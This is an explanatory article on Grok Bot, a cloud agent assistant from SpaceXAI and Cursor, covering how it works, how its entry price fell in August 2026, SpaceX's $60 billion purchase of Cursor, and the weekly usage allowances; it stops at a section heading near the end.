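# How Grok Bot went from $300 a month to the $20 Cursor plan, and the SpaceX–Cursor deal behind it

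## What is Grok Bot, and which subscriptions is it sold through?

Grok Bot is an assistant made of AI agents that do office and personal work on a computer in the cloud. SpaceXAI, the artificial-intelligence business of Elon Musk's rocket company SpaceX, launched it on 11 August 2026 with Cursor, a maker of AI coding software that SpaceX bought the same year. When a user messages it a task, Grok Bot signs in to the necessary websites and apps, works there, and sends back a result or a request for approval. It is available only through certain paid plans for Cursor and for Grok, SpaceXAI's chatbot.

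An agent is a program that uses a language model to take actions as well as answer questions. The model reads the task and picks an action, such as searching a mailbox or opening a web page. Other software carries out the action, and the model reads the result and picks the next one, until the job is finished or a person has to step in. Each pass through this loop is an agent step. The model processes text as tokens, which are short words or pieces of longer ones, and sellers of AI models usually charge by the token.

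Each of these agents is called a Bot, with a capital B. On launch day, SpaceXAI's *Grok Bot*, the documentation's overview page, defined a Bot as "a single persistent, named agent". A Bot keeps its memory and preferences from one job to the next. Cursor's *Work with Grok Bot* recommends a separate Bot for work that has its own goal, tools, approval rules or schedule, so one person might keep a Bot for expenses and another for recruiting.

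### One job, from message to finished work

SpaceXAI advertises Bots for sorting an inbox, among other jobs. The November edition of its *Grok Bot* describes a Bot that goes through overnight mail before the user is up, drafts replies to the threads that need one, and leaves every draft for the user to send.

To set this up, the user first connects Gmail by signing in on Google's own page. The connection lets a Bot search and read the mailbox, write drafts, send mail and apply labels, according to SpaceXAI's *Use the computer and apps*. It covers one mailbox at a time and cannot do anything the account could not do. The user then tells the Bot in ordinary words to sort what came in overnight, draft answers where someone is waiting for one, and send nothing. SpaceXAI's *Approvals, security, and privacy* advises users to say where a Bot must stop, especially for sending messages, spending money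 and deleting things.

The Bot now searches for new mail, opens the threads, labels them and writes its drafts, so one message from the user leads to many agent steps. Auto Review, which also relies on a model, checks each action before it happens and lets most of them go ahead. When it stops one, a card in the chat shows the proposed action and its details, and the user can allow it once, allow it and similar actions from then on, or refuse. After a refusal, the Bot doesn't try that action again until the user sends another message. Approval applies only to actions the Bot hasn't taken yet, so it can't undo earlier ones.

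At the end, the user has a labelled inbox and a set of drafts. SpaceXAI's *Grok Bot for Mobile* describes how the chat can show an editable draft with Send and Discard buttons. An ordinary chatbot could have written the same replies, but the user would have had to paste the incoming mail into the chat and copy the answers back to Gmail.

Grok Bot has a purpose-built connection to Gmail. For a service without one, it opens the site in a browser, where it clicks and types. The user can watch the screen and take over for steps the Bot cannot complete, such as a passkey or a bank's card check.

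Once the sorting works, the user can tell the Bot to do it every weekday at eight. That creates a routine, a stored instruction that runs on a schedule or when something happens, such as an email or Slack message arriving. Routines run in the cloud, even when the user's laptop is closed. If an action needs approval and nobody answers within 30 minutes, the approval card expires and the Bot does not take the action.

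### The computer the Bots share

Grok Bot does all this on a virtual computer in Cursor's cloud. Each user gets one, separated from everyone else's at the hardware level, and the phone and desktop apps are only for chatting, reviewing and approving, according to Cursor's *Grok Bot for Teams and Enterprise*. Copes, in *A deep dive into Grok Bot*, describes the computer as a managed Linux machine that persists between jobs. It has a browser, a file system and a terminal, which is a text window for typing commands.

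All of a user's Bots share one computer. Each Bot has its own screen, so several can work in browsers at once, but each can handle only one browser task at a time. Bots can also message each other and work together in a group chat. SpaceXAI's *Introducing Grok Bot* (2026) describes employees who run a "chief of staff" Bot over a set of specialists for email, expenses, recruiting and bug fixes. In another of the company's examples, one Bot collects the week's figures, a second uses them to draft a marketing campaign, and a third reviews the draft before the user sees it. Sharing a computer makes these handovers simple because a file saved by one Bot is already available to the next.

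The user gives Grok Bot access to the mail, calendars and documents in every connected app, to any website where the shared browser is signed in, and, under a separate permission, to the command line of the user's own computer. All of a user's Bots share files, browser cookies and signed-in sessions, and SpaceXAI tells users not to treat separate Bots as a security boundary. Cursor's *Grok Bot Terms* make the customer responsible for what the Bots do and describe the approval controls as "aids only".

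### Why it costs more to run than a chatbot

A chatbot computes only while it is answering a message, so reading and typing speed limits how much most subscribers can use. Grok Bot doesn't have that limit because one message can start a long chain of agent steps. At each step, the model has to process the instructions, the conversation so far and the latest result, so steps become more expensive as the conversation grows. In a thread on Cursor's forum, *Grok Bot Ultra users*, one reply lists starting a fresh conversation for each task as the biggest saving, because a long session is "far pricier per turn".

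Routines run without a person prompting them each time. SpaceXAI's *Skills and routines* sets a minimum of five minutes between scheduled runs, so a single routine could run 288 times a day, and one Bot can own up to 50 routines. SpaceXAI warns that even an hourly routine, which runs 24 times a day, can use up a week's included usage in a day. The seller also has to keep a computer available for each user, which a plain chatbot does not need.

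Cursor had a milder form of this problem with its coding product. Until mid-2025, subscribers got 500 requests, whatever each request involved. Willison (2025) pointed out that sending a large amount of text to an expensive model could cost far more than sending a short request to a cheap one, and suspected that Cursor was losing money on its savvier users. Cursor then replaced the request limit with a $20 budget for model use and charged for tokens beyond it. Grok Bot use is also measured by the work involved. According to Cursor's *Plans and billing*, the free trial credit runs down with agent steps and tokens, regardless of the number of messages.

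### The makers and their names

The business behind Grok began 2026 as xAI, Musk's AI company. SpaceX acquired it in February. In May, Musk said xAI would stop being a separate company under SpaceX, and on 6 July the business announced on X that it was now SpaceXAI (Engadget, *xAI is now officially known as SpaceXAI*, 2026). It also owns the social network X (Gizmodo, 2026), which is why X's paid plans come up later in the history of Grok Bot's price.

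Musk announced the last renaming on 4 October 2026, when a user on X asked him about changing SpaceXAI to SpaceXSI and he replied, "Yes, we will make that change." SI stands for "super intelligence", the term US President Donald Trump had been urging in place of "artificial intelligence". Musk gave no timetable, and the exact day of the switch is unclear. The company's X account still had the old name when Reuters' *Musk says he will rename SpaceXAI to SpaceXSI* (2026) appeared that day. By early November, Cursor's billing documentation referred to SpaceXSI, though it also named xAI as the company that bills for SuperGrok. Engadget's *SpaceXAI Grok Bot availability just keeps growing* (2026) still used the previous name in its headline on 8 November. The name SpaceXAI fits August and September, when the price fell, and SpaceXSI fits October onward.

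Cursor is the name of both a coding product and the company that makes it, whose legal name is Anysphere. In July, Peers still called the company a "soon-to-be subsidiary" of SpaceX in *SpaceX Makes AI Advances, With a Little Help From Cursor*. Grok Bot runs in Cursor's cloud, uses Cursor's login system and, on the plans sold in August, counts usage on a Cursor account even when the subscriber pays for Grok.

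### The two families of plans

Two companies with existing customers released Grok Bot, so it could be sold through two sets of subscriptions. In August 2026, the relevant Grok plans were SuperGrok, SuperGrok Plus and SuperGrok Heavy. The Cursor plans were Pro, Pro+ and Ultra for individuals, and Teams Standard and Teams Premium seats for companies.

People had bought the two families of plans for different things. A SuperGrok plan allowed longer chats with the Grok chatbot and more image and video generation. The cheapest version, SuperGrok Lite, which PiunikaWeb (2026) described in March as a new $10 tier, offered chats twice as long as the free ones and a handful of images and six-second videos a day. Lite does not include Grok Bot. A Cursor plan provided AI help with writing software, and a Teams plan, sold by the seat, provided the same for a company's programmers.

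For Grok Bot, Cursor treats the individual plans as three matching tiers:

| Tier for Grok Bot usage | Grok family | Cursor family |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest | SuperGrok | Cursor Pro |
| Middle | SuperGrok Plus | Cursor Pro+ |
| Highest | SuperGrok Heavy | Cursor Ultra |

Teams seats are not part of these tiers and get the Teams plan's allowance. Matching tiers may differ in price because each subscription also includes either the chatbot or the coding product.

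At launch, only the top plans in each family included Grok Bot: SuperGrok Heavy, Cursor Ultra and Teams Premium. Ten days later, SpaceXAI added the middle tier and Standard team seats (*Grok Bot is now included with more plans*, 2026), and it added the lowest tier before the end of the month. Cursor subscribers sign in to Grok Bot with their existing Cursor accounts. SuperGrok subscribers must also link their Grok account to a Cursor account, after which their SuperGrok plan covers the usage.

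Neither company sold a separate Grok Bot subscription at any point in this sequence. Cursor says customers don't need one, so there are no separate refunds either. The cost of Grok Bot therefore depends on what a person was already paying for. A programmer who had a Cursor plan when Grok Bot was added got it without buying anything new, but someone who only wants their inbox sorted has to pay for a chatbot or coding plan. The price that can be compared over time is the entry price, which is the monthly price of the cheapest plan that includes Grok Bot. There is one entry price for individuals and another for team seats.

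## How did the entry price fall from $300 to $20?

The entry price for individuals fell in two steps over 15 days. It was $200 a month on 11 August 2026, $60 from 21 August and $20 from 26 August. The often-quoted $300 is the price of SuperGrok Heavy, the most expensive of the three plans that included Grok Bot at launch. SpaceXAI and Cursor lowered the entry price by adding Grok Bot to cheaper plans. They don't appear to have cut the price of any plan.

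| Date (2026) | Plans added | Monthly price | Entry price, individuals | Entry price, team seats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 August | SuperGrok Heavy; Cursor Ultra; Teams Premium | $300; $200; $120 a seat | $200 | $120 |
| 21 August | SuperGrok Plus; Cursor Pro+; Teams Standard | $100; $60; $40 a seat | $60 | $40 |
| 26 August | SuperGrok; Cursor Pro | $30; $20 | $20 | $40 |
| 3 September | Grok Enterprise; Cursor Enterprise | No price announced; first two weeks free | $20 | $40 |

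### Launch day: three plans

At launch, Grok Bot was available to subscribers of SuperGrok Heavy, Cursor Ultra and Cursor Teams Premium. SpaceXAI named these plans in its launch post, which offered enterprise customers only a waitlist. Hall (2026) listed the same three on the morning of the launch in *Grok Bot is an all-new iPhone and Mac app from SpaceXAI*, an article for the Apple news site 9to5Mac. Constellation Research also listed them in *SpaceXAI launches Grok Bot work assistant* and expected enterprise plans soon.

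The launch-day prices come from Tech Dev Notes, a website that logs changes to other companies' sites. According to its *xAI Website* (2026), SpaceXAI advertised Grok Bot that day with Cursor Ultra at $200 a month and Teams Premium at $120 a seat. SpaceXAI also told existing Ultra and SuperGrok Heavy subscribers that their plan included it. A new subscriber could therefore get Grok Bot with a $200-a-month plan from the first day.

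### 21 August: the middle tier and a free trial

Ten days after the launch, SpaceXAI added SuperGrok Plus at $100, Cursor Pro+ at $60 and Teams Standard at $40 a seat. It had introduced SuperGrok Plus on 7 August, according to Tech Dev Notes, but left it out of the Grok Bot launch four days later.

Cursor updated its help pages the same evening. According to Tech Dev Notes' *Cursor Help* (2026), the new rules included Grok Bot in Pro+ and Ultra but not in Pro. Every member of a self-serve team, meaning one that signs up online without going through Cursor's sales staff, could now use Grok Bot without a Premium seat.

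Cursor also changed what happened when a Grok subscriber linked their Grok and Cursor accounts. On 19 August, Cursor warned on its help pages that claiming Grok Bot through SuperGrok Heavy could cancel an existing Cursor Pro or Pro+ plan billed through Stripe, as Tech Dev Notes recorded. Two days later, Cursor said linking the accounts granted Grok Bot usage and did not affect the subscriber's Cursor plan. The link was permanent, though, and the subscriber could not move it to a different account.

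People outside the eligible plans could take a free trial. Basenor's *Grok 4.6 on Vertex AI and Grok Bot Free Trial* (2026), an article on a Tesla accessories shop's news page, described it as seven days of limited usage. The trial required a credit card but was free unless the user chose to subscribe. Basenor, relying on a post from Grok's X account, presented it as part of the 21 August expansion, but Cursor's help pages already described a seven-day trial with a usage credit on 19 August. The trial doesn't change the entry price because it didn't give anyone continuing access.

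### 26 August: the $20 plan

The date of the drop to $20 is easy to get wrong because much of the attention came later. In early September, Hall's *SpaceXAI expands Grok Bot to iPad as access expands to cheaper plans* reported the $20 Cursor Pro option together with the iPad and Android apps, but only the apps were new that week. Hall wrote only that the price had come down "over the last few weeks", so a hurried reader could think the $20 plan had arrived with the apps.

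At 18:07 UTC on Wednesday 26 August, Tech Dev Notes logged changes to SpaceXAI's Grok Bot and pricing pages, which now showed Cursor Pro at $20 and SuperGrok at $30. SpaceXAI had also moved Grok Bot access onto the SuperGrok tier. The log's previous entry, an hour earlier, was about job advertisements, so the new plans probably went up at around 11 a.m. in California. At about 19:07 UTC, Tech Dev Notes logged the expansion of access to SuperGrok, Cursor Pro and all Cursor Teams plans.

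The company's own news index has the same date. SpaceXAI (2026) lists a 26 August post titled "Grok Bot is now included with more plans", which names SuperGrok and Cursor Pro. The 21 August announcement had the same title, and the company seems to have rewritten and redated it. On 25 August, the post still had the earlier date and a shorter list of plans. By November, the index had only one entry under that title, dated 26 August, so it leaves out the five days when the cheapest individual plan with Grok Bot cost $60.

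Cursor's help pages also rule out an earlier date, since on 21 August they listed Pro as not including Grok Bot. The press may have noticed late because SpaceXAI did not feature the expansion at the top of its news page until 31 August, five days after it took effect.

### How large was the fall?

Hall wrote in September that Grok Bot "initially required a $300/month subscription" and now worked with a $20 one. The first claim is wrong. Hall's own launch-day report also listed Cursor Ultra, which cost $200, among the eligible plans. The drop from $300 to $20 compares the top Grok plan with the bottom Cursor plan.

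For an individual who wanted Grok Bot and didn't mind which company's plan included it, the price fell from $200 to $20 a month, or 90%. For someone who also wanted the Grok chatbot's paid features, it fell from $300 to $30, also 90%. Comparing $300 with $20 mixes these two cases. It gives a similar percentage, 93%, but overstates the saving for someone who wanted only Grok Bot by $100 a month.

The entry price fell less for companies than for individuals. By 21 August, the cheapest eligible team seat had dropped by two thirds, from $120 to $40. On launch day, a team seat was cheaper than individual access, which started at $200. The addition of Cursor Pro on 26 August lowered the individual price to $20, half the price of a Standard team seat, which stayed at $40.

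The entry price fell without a price cut. SuperGrok Heavy already cost $300 in May, according to Çelebi (2026) in *xAI launches Grok Build coding agent for developers*, a report on an earlier product for Heavy subscribers. Amplifying's *Grok Build* listed SuperGrok at $30 on 15 July, and Cursor Pro cost $20 earlier in the year. The expensive plans did not get cheaper when the middle tier was added. On 21 August, Basenor still listed Heavy at $300, Ultra at $200 and a Teams Premium seat at $120.

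Existing subscribers therefore got Grok Bot without any change to their bills. Someone who bought Ultra on 11 August only to try Grok Bot could have had access 15 days later for a tenth of the price. But the two plans have different weekly allowances, so although the entry price fell by 90%, the price of a given amount of work may not have fallen as much.

SpaceXAI had earlier released Grok Build, the coding agent in Çelebi's report, in the same order. In mid-May, only SuperGrok Heavy subscribers could use it. According to the company's news index, it was open to all SuperGrok and X Premium Plus subscribers by 25 May, and to every plan on the web and on mobile by 19 August. Grok Bot took about as long as Grok Build to move from the $300 Grok plan to the $30 one.

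The plans changed on 12 October, when the company combined Grok, Grok Bot, Cursor and X Premium (SpaceXSI, *Introducing The X Subscription*, 2026).

### Early September: phones, tablets and large organisations

The early September releases brought Grok Bot to more devices and to the large organisations that had been on the waitlist, but did not change either entry price.

At launch, Grok Bot had apps for iPhone, Mac, Windows and Linux, with Android listed as coming soon. The Android app followed in the first days of September. Cursor's *Grok Bot is Now Live on Android* said users could start a task on the phone, continue the same conversation on a desktop computer, and approve a Bot's actions from either. The app was still in beta and was included in the same Cursor and SuperGrok plans as the other apps.

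The iPad version was an update to the existing iPhone app that added a layout for the larger screen. Users could install it from the same App Store listing. iPhone in Canada's *Grok Bot Is Now Available to Download on iPad* dates the announcement to 4 September, when Matt Palmer posted screenshots on X.

Enterprise access began on 3 September. SpaceXAI gave Grok and Cursor Enterprise customers two weeks of free usage and let them invite their whole organisation, including people without a seat (*Grok Bot for Enterprise*, 2026). Cursor is a tool for programmers, so a customer's recruiters and accountants might not have had the seat they would normally need. Yet SpaceXAI reported that the heaviest business use of Grok Bot was outside engineering. Its examples included Bots that prepare shortlists of job candidates overnight and Bots that monitor spending on suppliers.

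SpaceXAI said the release also added access, network and audit controls, which a large company's administrators would expect before letting Bots into its systems. On its website, the company told administrators to switch Grok Bot on from their dashboard.

The free period ran until about 17 September, the last day of Grok Bot Galaxy, a three-day event of demonstrations and building sessions that SpaceXAI had scheduled in San Francisco. The announcement gave no price for usage after the free period and referred customers to the sales team, so there is no enterprise price to compare with the $40 team seat.

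## How did SpaceX come to own Cursor, and what did each side bring to Grok Bot?

In April 2026, SpaceX agreed to supply Cursor with computing capacity and gained the right to buy the company for $60 billion. It used that right on 16 June and completed the purchase on 14 August, paying in its own shares. SpaceXAI and Cursor had launched Grok Bot three days earlier, as partners under separate owners. Cursor supplied the accounts, the cloud computers and the system for counting and billing usage. SpaceXAI supplied the Grok name, a second group of paying subscribers and the data centres Cursor needed to train better models.

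### April: a partnership with an option to buy

The companies already had ties. In February, Andrew Milich and Jason Ginsberg, two of Cursor's most senior engineering leaders, left to join xAI and report directly to Musk, according to The American Bazaar. In mid-April, news reports described a plan for xAI to rent computing power to Cursor, which would train its latest model on tens of thousands of xAI's chips.

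The larger deal followed on 21 April, when SpaceX announced on X that it could buy Cursor for $60 billion later in the year or pay $10 billion for the companies' joint work. The post pre-empted a New York Times report that treated the acquisition as complete, according to The Next Web's *SpaceX secures option to buy AI coding startup Cursor for $60B*. The 72-word announcement left open whether the agreement was binding and whether another buyer could still bid, as PitchBook's *SpaceX x Cursor* (2026) pointed out.

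SpaceX also wrote that the two companies were working on "coding and knowledge work AI", according to Bloomberg Government's *SpaceX Has Deal for Right to Acquire Cursor for $60 Billion* (2026). Knowledge work covers office tasks such as research, correspondence and reporting. Cursor was known as a tool for programmers, so the mention of knowledge work was an early hint of a product like Grok Bot.

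SpaceX gave fuller terms in its *S-1/A*, the prospectus it filed in early June before selling shares to the public. There were two contracts. Under the compute agreement, SpaceX would let Cursor use GPUs, the chips that train and run AI models. The two companies would also improve existing models, including Grok, and might develop new models and related products together. Under the option agreement, SpaceX could buy Cursor at the set price but didn't have to.

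SpaceX would have owed Cursor $10 billion, a sixth of the purchase price, if it had given up the option or if Cursor had ended the agreement because of a serious breach by SpaceX. That was made up of a $1.5 billion termination fee and an $8.5 billion "deferred services fee". UPI (2026) described the larger amount as computing, but under the prospectus SpaceX would have owed it in cash, or in shares if it had not yet gone public. Mainly because of these fees, Fortune (2026) wrote in early June that the acquisition looked "highly likely".

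### June: SpaceX uses the option

SpaceX went public in mid-June and then had 30 days to decide whether to buy Cursor. It took two trading days, according to Bloomberg Law's *SpaceX Pounces on $60 Billion Cursor Takeover Days After IPO* (2026). Kirkland & Ellis, which advised Cursor, also dates the decision to 16 June in *Kirkland Advises Cursor on $60 Billion Acquisition by SpaceX* (2026) and expected the deal to close in the third quarter.

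Under the June agreement, SpaceX would pay a break-up fee of $10 billion if the deal collapsed under certain circumstances, or $4 billion if it failed because of antitrust problems, according to Reuters' *SpaceX locks in $60 billion Cursor deal to close gap with rivals*.

The price was fixed at $60 billion, so the number of shares SpaceX would issue depended on its share price. SpaceX would divide the $60 billion by the average closing price of its stock, weighted by trading volume, over the seven trading days before completion. At $135 a share, the example in its prospectus, the company would issue about 444 million shares.

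Investors disagreed about whether Cursor was worth the price. In April, PitchBook's analysts calculated that $60 billion was 30 times Cursor's annualized revenue, and subtitled their note "$60 billion more reasons to question the AI thesis". The investor Bill Ackman responded to such doubts in June, arguing that SpaceX's high valuation let it pay with a smaller share of itself. Figures in Sacra's *Why SpaceX bought Cursor* support this. The $60 billion was about 5% of SpaceX's value when it announced the April deal and about 2% when it exercised the option. That made the purchase cheaper for SpaceX's existing owners, but it has no bearing on whether Cursor's business justified the price.

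### August: regulatory clearance and completion

On 12 August, the day after Grok Bot's launch, SatNews reported that SpaceX had completed the regulatory procedures for the acquisition (*SpaceX Finalizes Regulatory Procedures to Close $60 Billion Acquisition of AI Platform*, 2026). Clearances arrived on schedule, according to Crowdfund Insider's *SpaceX Completes Acquisition of Cursor, Advancing AI Compute Strategy*, so the $4 billion antitrust fee never became due.

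The merger took effect on 14 August and made Anysphere, Cursor's legal entity, a wholly owned subsidiary of SpaceX. Some coverage came a day later, including *SpaceX has officially acquired AI coding startup Cursor* (Moon, 2026). *SpaceX completes all-stock Cursor acquisition at $60 billion implied value* (Nordqvist, 2026) calculates from SpaceX's closing filing that Cursor's owners exchanged their shares for rights to about 389 million SpaceX shares. Employees' vested stock awards added about 1.8 million, bringing the total to roughly 3% of SpaceX's shares.

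SpaceX also replaced about 29 million unvested stock awards and 44 million options that Cursor's employees held. These could add up to 73 million more shares if the awards vest and employees exercise the options. SpaceX paid no cash except small amounts in place of fractional shares.

### What Cursor needed

Cursor was growing quickly, but it depended on models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, all of which had competing products. The investor Tunguz argued in April that this dependence also put pressure on Cursor's profit margins. When a subscriber used one of these companies' models, part of the subscription money went to that company.

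Cursor also faced new competition from rivals' agents, which could do a whole coding job from the terminal. Its own business was built around an editor, where a programmer writes code with AI help. According to Sacra, Cursor declared a state of emergency and gave priority to training its own model. *Cursor and SpaceX* (kwokchain, 2026), an essay on the deal, describes a company that was doing extremely well while people wondered whether it was already finished.

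Cursor had started building its own family of coding models, Composer, which it first released less than six months before the April deal. It made the first version by training an open-source model further for coding. For Composer 1.5, it increased reinforcement learning more than twentyfold. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behaviour that succeeds. Composer 2 added more pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from very large amounts of text and code. By April, Cursor was starting to pretrain models from scratch, according to kwokchain.

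Each stage needed more computing power than the last. In its April post, *Cursor partners with SpaceX on model training*, Cursor wrote that it had been "bottlenecked by compute" and would now train on Colossus, xAI's data-centre complex in the Memphis area. kwokchain estimated that competing with the best models would cost billions of dollars and questioned whether Cursor could get enough chips at any price. Nordqvist reports that Cursor had $2.7 billion in cash at the end of January. Even with that much, it would have struggled to compete alone for long.

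SpaceX had computing capacity to offer. Its prospectus listed the power of its Colossus and Colossus II data centres as about one gigawatt. In May, SpaceX agreed to rent capacity that included about 325,000 GPUs to Anthropic, and said it still had enough for its own models.

### What SpaceXAI needed

SpaceXAI, by contrast, owned computing capacity and a model, but few programmers were choosing that model. Tunguz tracked the use of xAI's models on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models. Weekly use grew to nearly 6 trillion tokens between August and November 2025, then fell 90% to 0.6 trillion by April 2026. By then, Anthropic's models were processing more than 100 times as much. These figures leave out people who use Grok through other channels, such as its own site or X, but developers on OpenRouter can switch models easily, so the fall is a fair sign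 of what they preferred.

The company had also lost people. kwokchain wrote in April that its research leadership had been "entirely hollowed out" since the merger with SpaceX. Buying Cursor brought in a team that had trained three versions of a coding model in under six months.

In the prospectus, SpaceX gave two main reasons for the partnership, data and distribution. Programmers using Cursor write prompts, try the resulting code, correct it and decide how a program should fit together, and SpaceX expected access to this record to improve Grok. Code is especially useful for training because running it quickly shows whether it works. Cursor could also offer SpaceX's models to people who already spent their working day in its product.

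Those people also paid. The following figures for Cursor come from different points before the acquisition.

| Date | Cursor's business | Source |
|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | Announced more than $1 billion in annual revenue | UPI |
| 31 January 2026 | $3.1 billion in assets, including $2.7 billion in cash; $550 million in liabilities | Nordqvist |
| April 2026 | $2 billion in revenue a year at its current pace; more than 1 million daily active users | PitchBook |
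| June 2026 | About $2.6 billion a year from business customers at its current pace | Reuters |

The April and June figures are unaudited and annualised, meaning they project revenue from a recent period over a full year. Growth was clearly fast, but the June figure covers only business customers, so it isn't directly comparable with April's. Cursor was valued at almost $30 billion at the end of 2025, and by April it was reportedly in talks to raise money at a $50 billion valuation, according to Fortune (2026). By Nordqvist's calculation, the $60 billion price was about 23 times the June revenue figure.

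Cursor was a large addition to SpaceX's AI division, which includes Grok and X. In the first quarter of 2026, the division had revenue of $818 million and an operating loss of almost $2.5 billion. At its April pace, Cursor would bring in $500 million a quarter, about 60% of the division's first-quarter revenue. The division's revenue rose to $2.56 billion in the second quarter, but most of that came from AI services and computing infrastructure, a category that includes renting capacity to other companies.

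Musk told SpaceX employees at an August meeting that the company "must succeed on the software front" and predicted that AI revenue would pass all of SpaceX's other revenue by September, according to a Bloomberg report cited in Channel Insider's *SpaceX Completes $60 Billion Acquisition of AI Coding Startup Cursor*. The prediction was ambitious, since SpaceX's connectivity business, which includes Starlink, had alone brought in nearly $3.3 billion in the first quarter.

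### The models they built together

Nordqvist reports that under the April partnership, SpaceX provided the GPUs and Cursor contributed staff, datasets, technical documentation, workflows, prompts and code. By July, Peers was crediting Cursor with some help in SpaceX's recent AI advances.

The companies trained Grok 4.6 together and released it on 12 August, one day after Grok Bot and two days before the merger closed. In *Cursor is now a part of SpaceX*, its post announcing the completed merger, Cursor called Grok 4.6 "an early look" at what the two companies could build. It also expected to use SpaceX's GPUs to build stronger models that were "more economical to run", and said customers would get them at lower cost.

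A cheaper model would matter a great deal for Grok Bot because one request can lead to dozens of agent steps. But Cursor was describing an expectation, and neither it nor SpaceX's closing filing gave a forecast of savings.

### Cursor's part in Grok Bot

Grok Bot depends on Cursor for much of the service around the model. Cursor provides the accounts, the cloud computers, the usage records and the servers from which users download the desktop app. It also bills for any extra usage that a subscriber has turned on.

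Cursor already had most of this, so the two companies didn't have to build it all from scratch. It had sold subscriptions to programmers for years, and since switching to usage-based pricing in 2025, it had gained experience with costs that vary widely from task to task. It also had team plans, in which an administrator managed each company's seats.

This made it easy to add Grok Bot to more Cursor plans. Cursor Pro subscribers already had an account, a payment method and a usage record, so the company mainly had to change the list of eligible plans and set an allowance for each. Grok subscribers were harder to add because they came from a separate system and first had to link their accounts to Cursor.

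When Grok Bot launched, Cursor and SpaceX had different owners, so it mattered which company received a subscriber's money and which one paid for the computing. SpaceX took ownership of Cursor on 14 August, and the two expansions to cheaper plans followed 7 and 12 days later. Common ownership may have made the expansions simpler, though the companies could have made the same change by contract. The expansions were not necessarily cheap, because every additional user could run Bots that consumed tokens and computing time.

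### Would Cursor stay neutral?

The deal gave Cursor the computing capacity it wanted, but it raised the question of whether existing customers would still be able to choose whichever model worked best. Programmers could use Cursor with models from several companies, and one of those companies now owned it. SpaceX could make Grok cheaper in Cursor, show it first or limit the other models, and it had said before the purchase that it wanted to integrate its models "more directly into developer workflows".

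Cursor needed models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which SpaceX named as key competitors in its prospectus. Any of them might hesitate to supply a product owned by a rival, especially one that planned to use data from programmers' work to improve Grok. Channel Insider described the result as a new dependency for Cursor, which was now tied to SpaceX's broader AI strategy.

Cursor's reply mostly described what customers would gain. In its post about the deal's completion, Cursor promised better models at lower cost and said it was "keeping the work familiar", but made no commitment about other companies' models. Nordqvist noted that day that the companies had not disclosed whether Cursor would keep offering the same access to those models. SpaceX also had not said whether Cursor's name, prices or management would change.

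SpaceX had a commercial reason to keep the other models in Cursor. It now received Cursor's subscription revenue whichever model a programmer picked. If programmers left because a favourite model had disappeared, SpaceX would lose that revenue, slowing the growth in AI revenue that Musk may have wanted. Cursor had never been fully independent, since before the deal it relied on suppliers that competed with it. Tunguz saw the partnership as a way to gain independence from them.

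The suppliers had their own ties to SpaceX. Anthropic had agreed to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for computing capacity through May 2029. That is $15 billion a year, more than five times Cursor's annualised business revenue in June. Google's parent company, Alphabet, was an investor in Cursor, and a Google executive, Donald Harrison, sat on SpaceX's board. These ties gave both sides something to lose from a dispute, but they were weaker than a promise to customers, because either Anthropic or SpaceX could end their agreements with 90 days' notice after the first three months.

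## What usage does each plan include, and what happens when it runs out?

Every plan with Grok Bot includes a weekly usage allowance, which is larger on more expensive plans. When the allowance runs out, Grok Bot either stops until the reset or continues at extra cost, depending on the account's settings. Cursor describes the allowances in words such as "generous" but does not give their size, so buyers can't work out in advance how much Grok Bot will do on a given plan.

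These rules apply to legacy plans, meaning the separate Cursor, SuperGrok and X Premium plans sold before 12 October 2026. Cursor had published nearly the same rules before that date. Existing Cursor subscribers can keep their plans. On the newer plans, Grok Bot shares one weekly usage pool with Cursor and the Grok apps, and subscribers pay for extra usage in advance.

### What counts as usage

As with the trial credit, usage on a paid plan depends on how much work the Bots do. In *Grok Bot Ultra users*, a member of Cursor's staff said that tools, the browser, subagents (helpers that a Bot starts for part of a job) and rereading the conversation at every turn use up the allowance. Even a very long conversation uses nothing while idle.

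Coding is partly an exception. A Bot can hand a programming job to a separate Cursor cloud agent. The Bot's coordination then counts against the Grok Bot allowance, while the agent's work counts against the subscriber's Cursor plan. This makes the allowance last longer for programmers, but not for someone who has only a SuperGrok plan.

A Cursor Pro subscriber has three usage allowances. The one for Grok Bot resets weekly, and the two for coding reset monthly. One coding allowance covers Cursor's own models and Grok, and the other covers models from companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI. Unused allowances do not roll over, according to Cursor's *Usage and limits*. A programmer can save most of a month's coding usage for one busy week, but someone who skips a week of Grok Bot loses that week's allowance.

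### How large are the allowances?

Cursor later added X Premium+, one of X's paid plans, to the lowest of the three matching tiers. Cursor describes each tier's usage in words, without numbers.

| Tier | Cursor plan | Plans that qualify through an account link | Cursor's description of the Cursor plan's usage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | Pro, $20 | SuperGrok, $30; X Premium+ | "Weekly usage, below Pro+" |
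| Middle | Pro+, $60 | SuperGrok Plus, $100 | "Generous weekly usage, below Ultra" |
| Highest | Ultra, $200 | SuperGrok Heavy, $300 | "Highest weekly usage" |

The table shows the order of the tiers but not how much they differ. Ultra costs ten times as much as Pro, but Cursor's wording doesn't show whether it includes five times as much Grok Bot usage or twenty.

Cursor publishes some figures for coding, which are easy to mistake for Grok Bot's. In *Question about First-party models pool limits*, a thread on Cursor's forum, a customer quoted the monthly budgets for using other companies' models: $20 on Pro, $70 on Pro+ and $400 on Ultra. A staff member replied that Cursor generally positions Ultra as about 20 times Pro "for total volume", but that it does not publish an exact multiplier for its own models. The thread was about coding allowances, so the 20-to-1 ratio may not apply to Grok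 Bot.

On legacy Teams plans, a Premium seat has five times the allowance of a Standard seat for three times the price, according to Cursor's *Team Pricing*. Grok Bot draws on the seat's allowance, so a Premium seat probably includes five times as much Grok Bot usage too. The details are unclear, though, because Cursor describes the seat allowances as monthly but also refers to a team member's weekly Grok Bot usage.

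The company publishes usage for the plans it introduced in October as multiples. Cursor's *Pricing* lists Premium, Super and Ultra at 4, 15 and 50 times the usage of Plus, a cheaper plan that does not include Grok Bot. Super therefore has 3.75 times the usage of Premium, and Ultra has 12.5 times. xAI's *Meet Grok Bot* gives these as 3.5 and 12, a difference that may just be rounding. The company has not disclosed the starting amount behind these multiples, and it does not appear to have published an absolute amount of Grok Bot usage, in tokens, steps or dollars, for any plan, old or new.

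Grok Bot's settings show how much of the weekly allowance a subscriber has used, so someone who starts on the cheapest plan can check how much a typical job uses before paying for a higher tier.

### Getting usage from a Grok or X subscription

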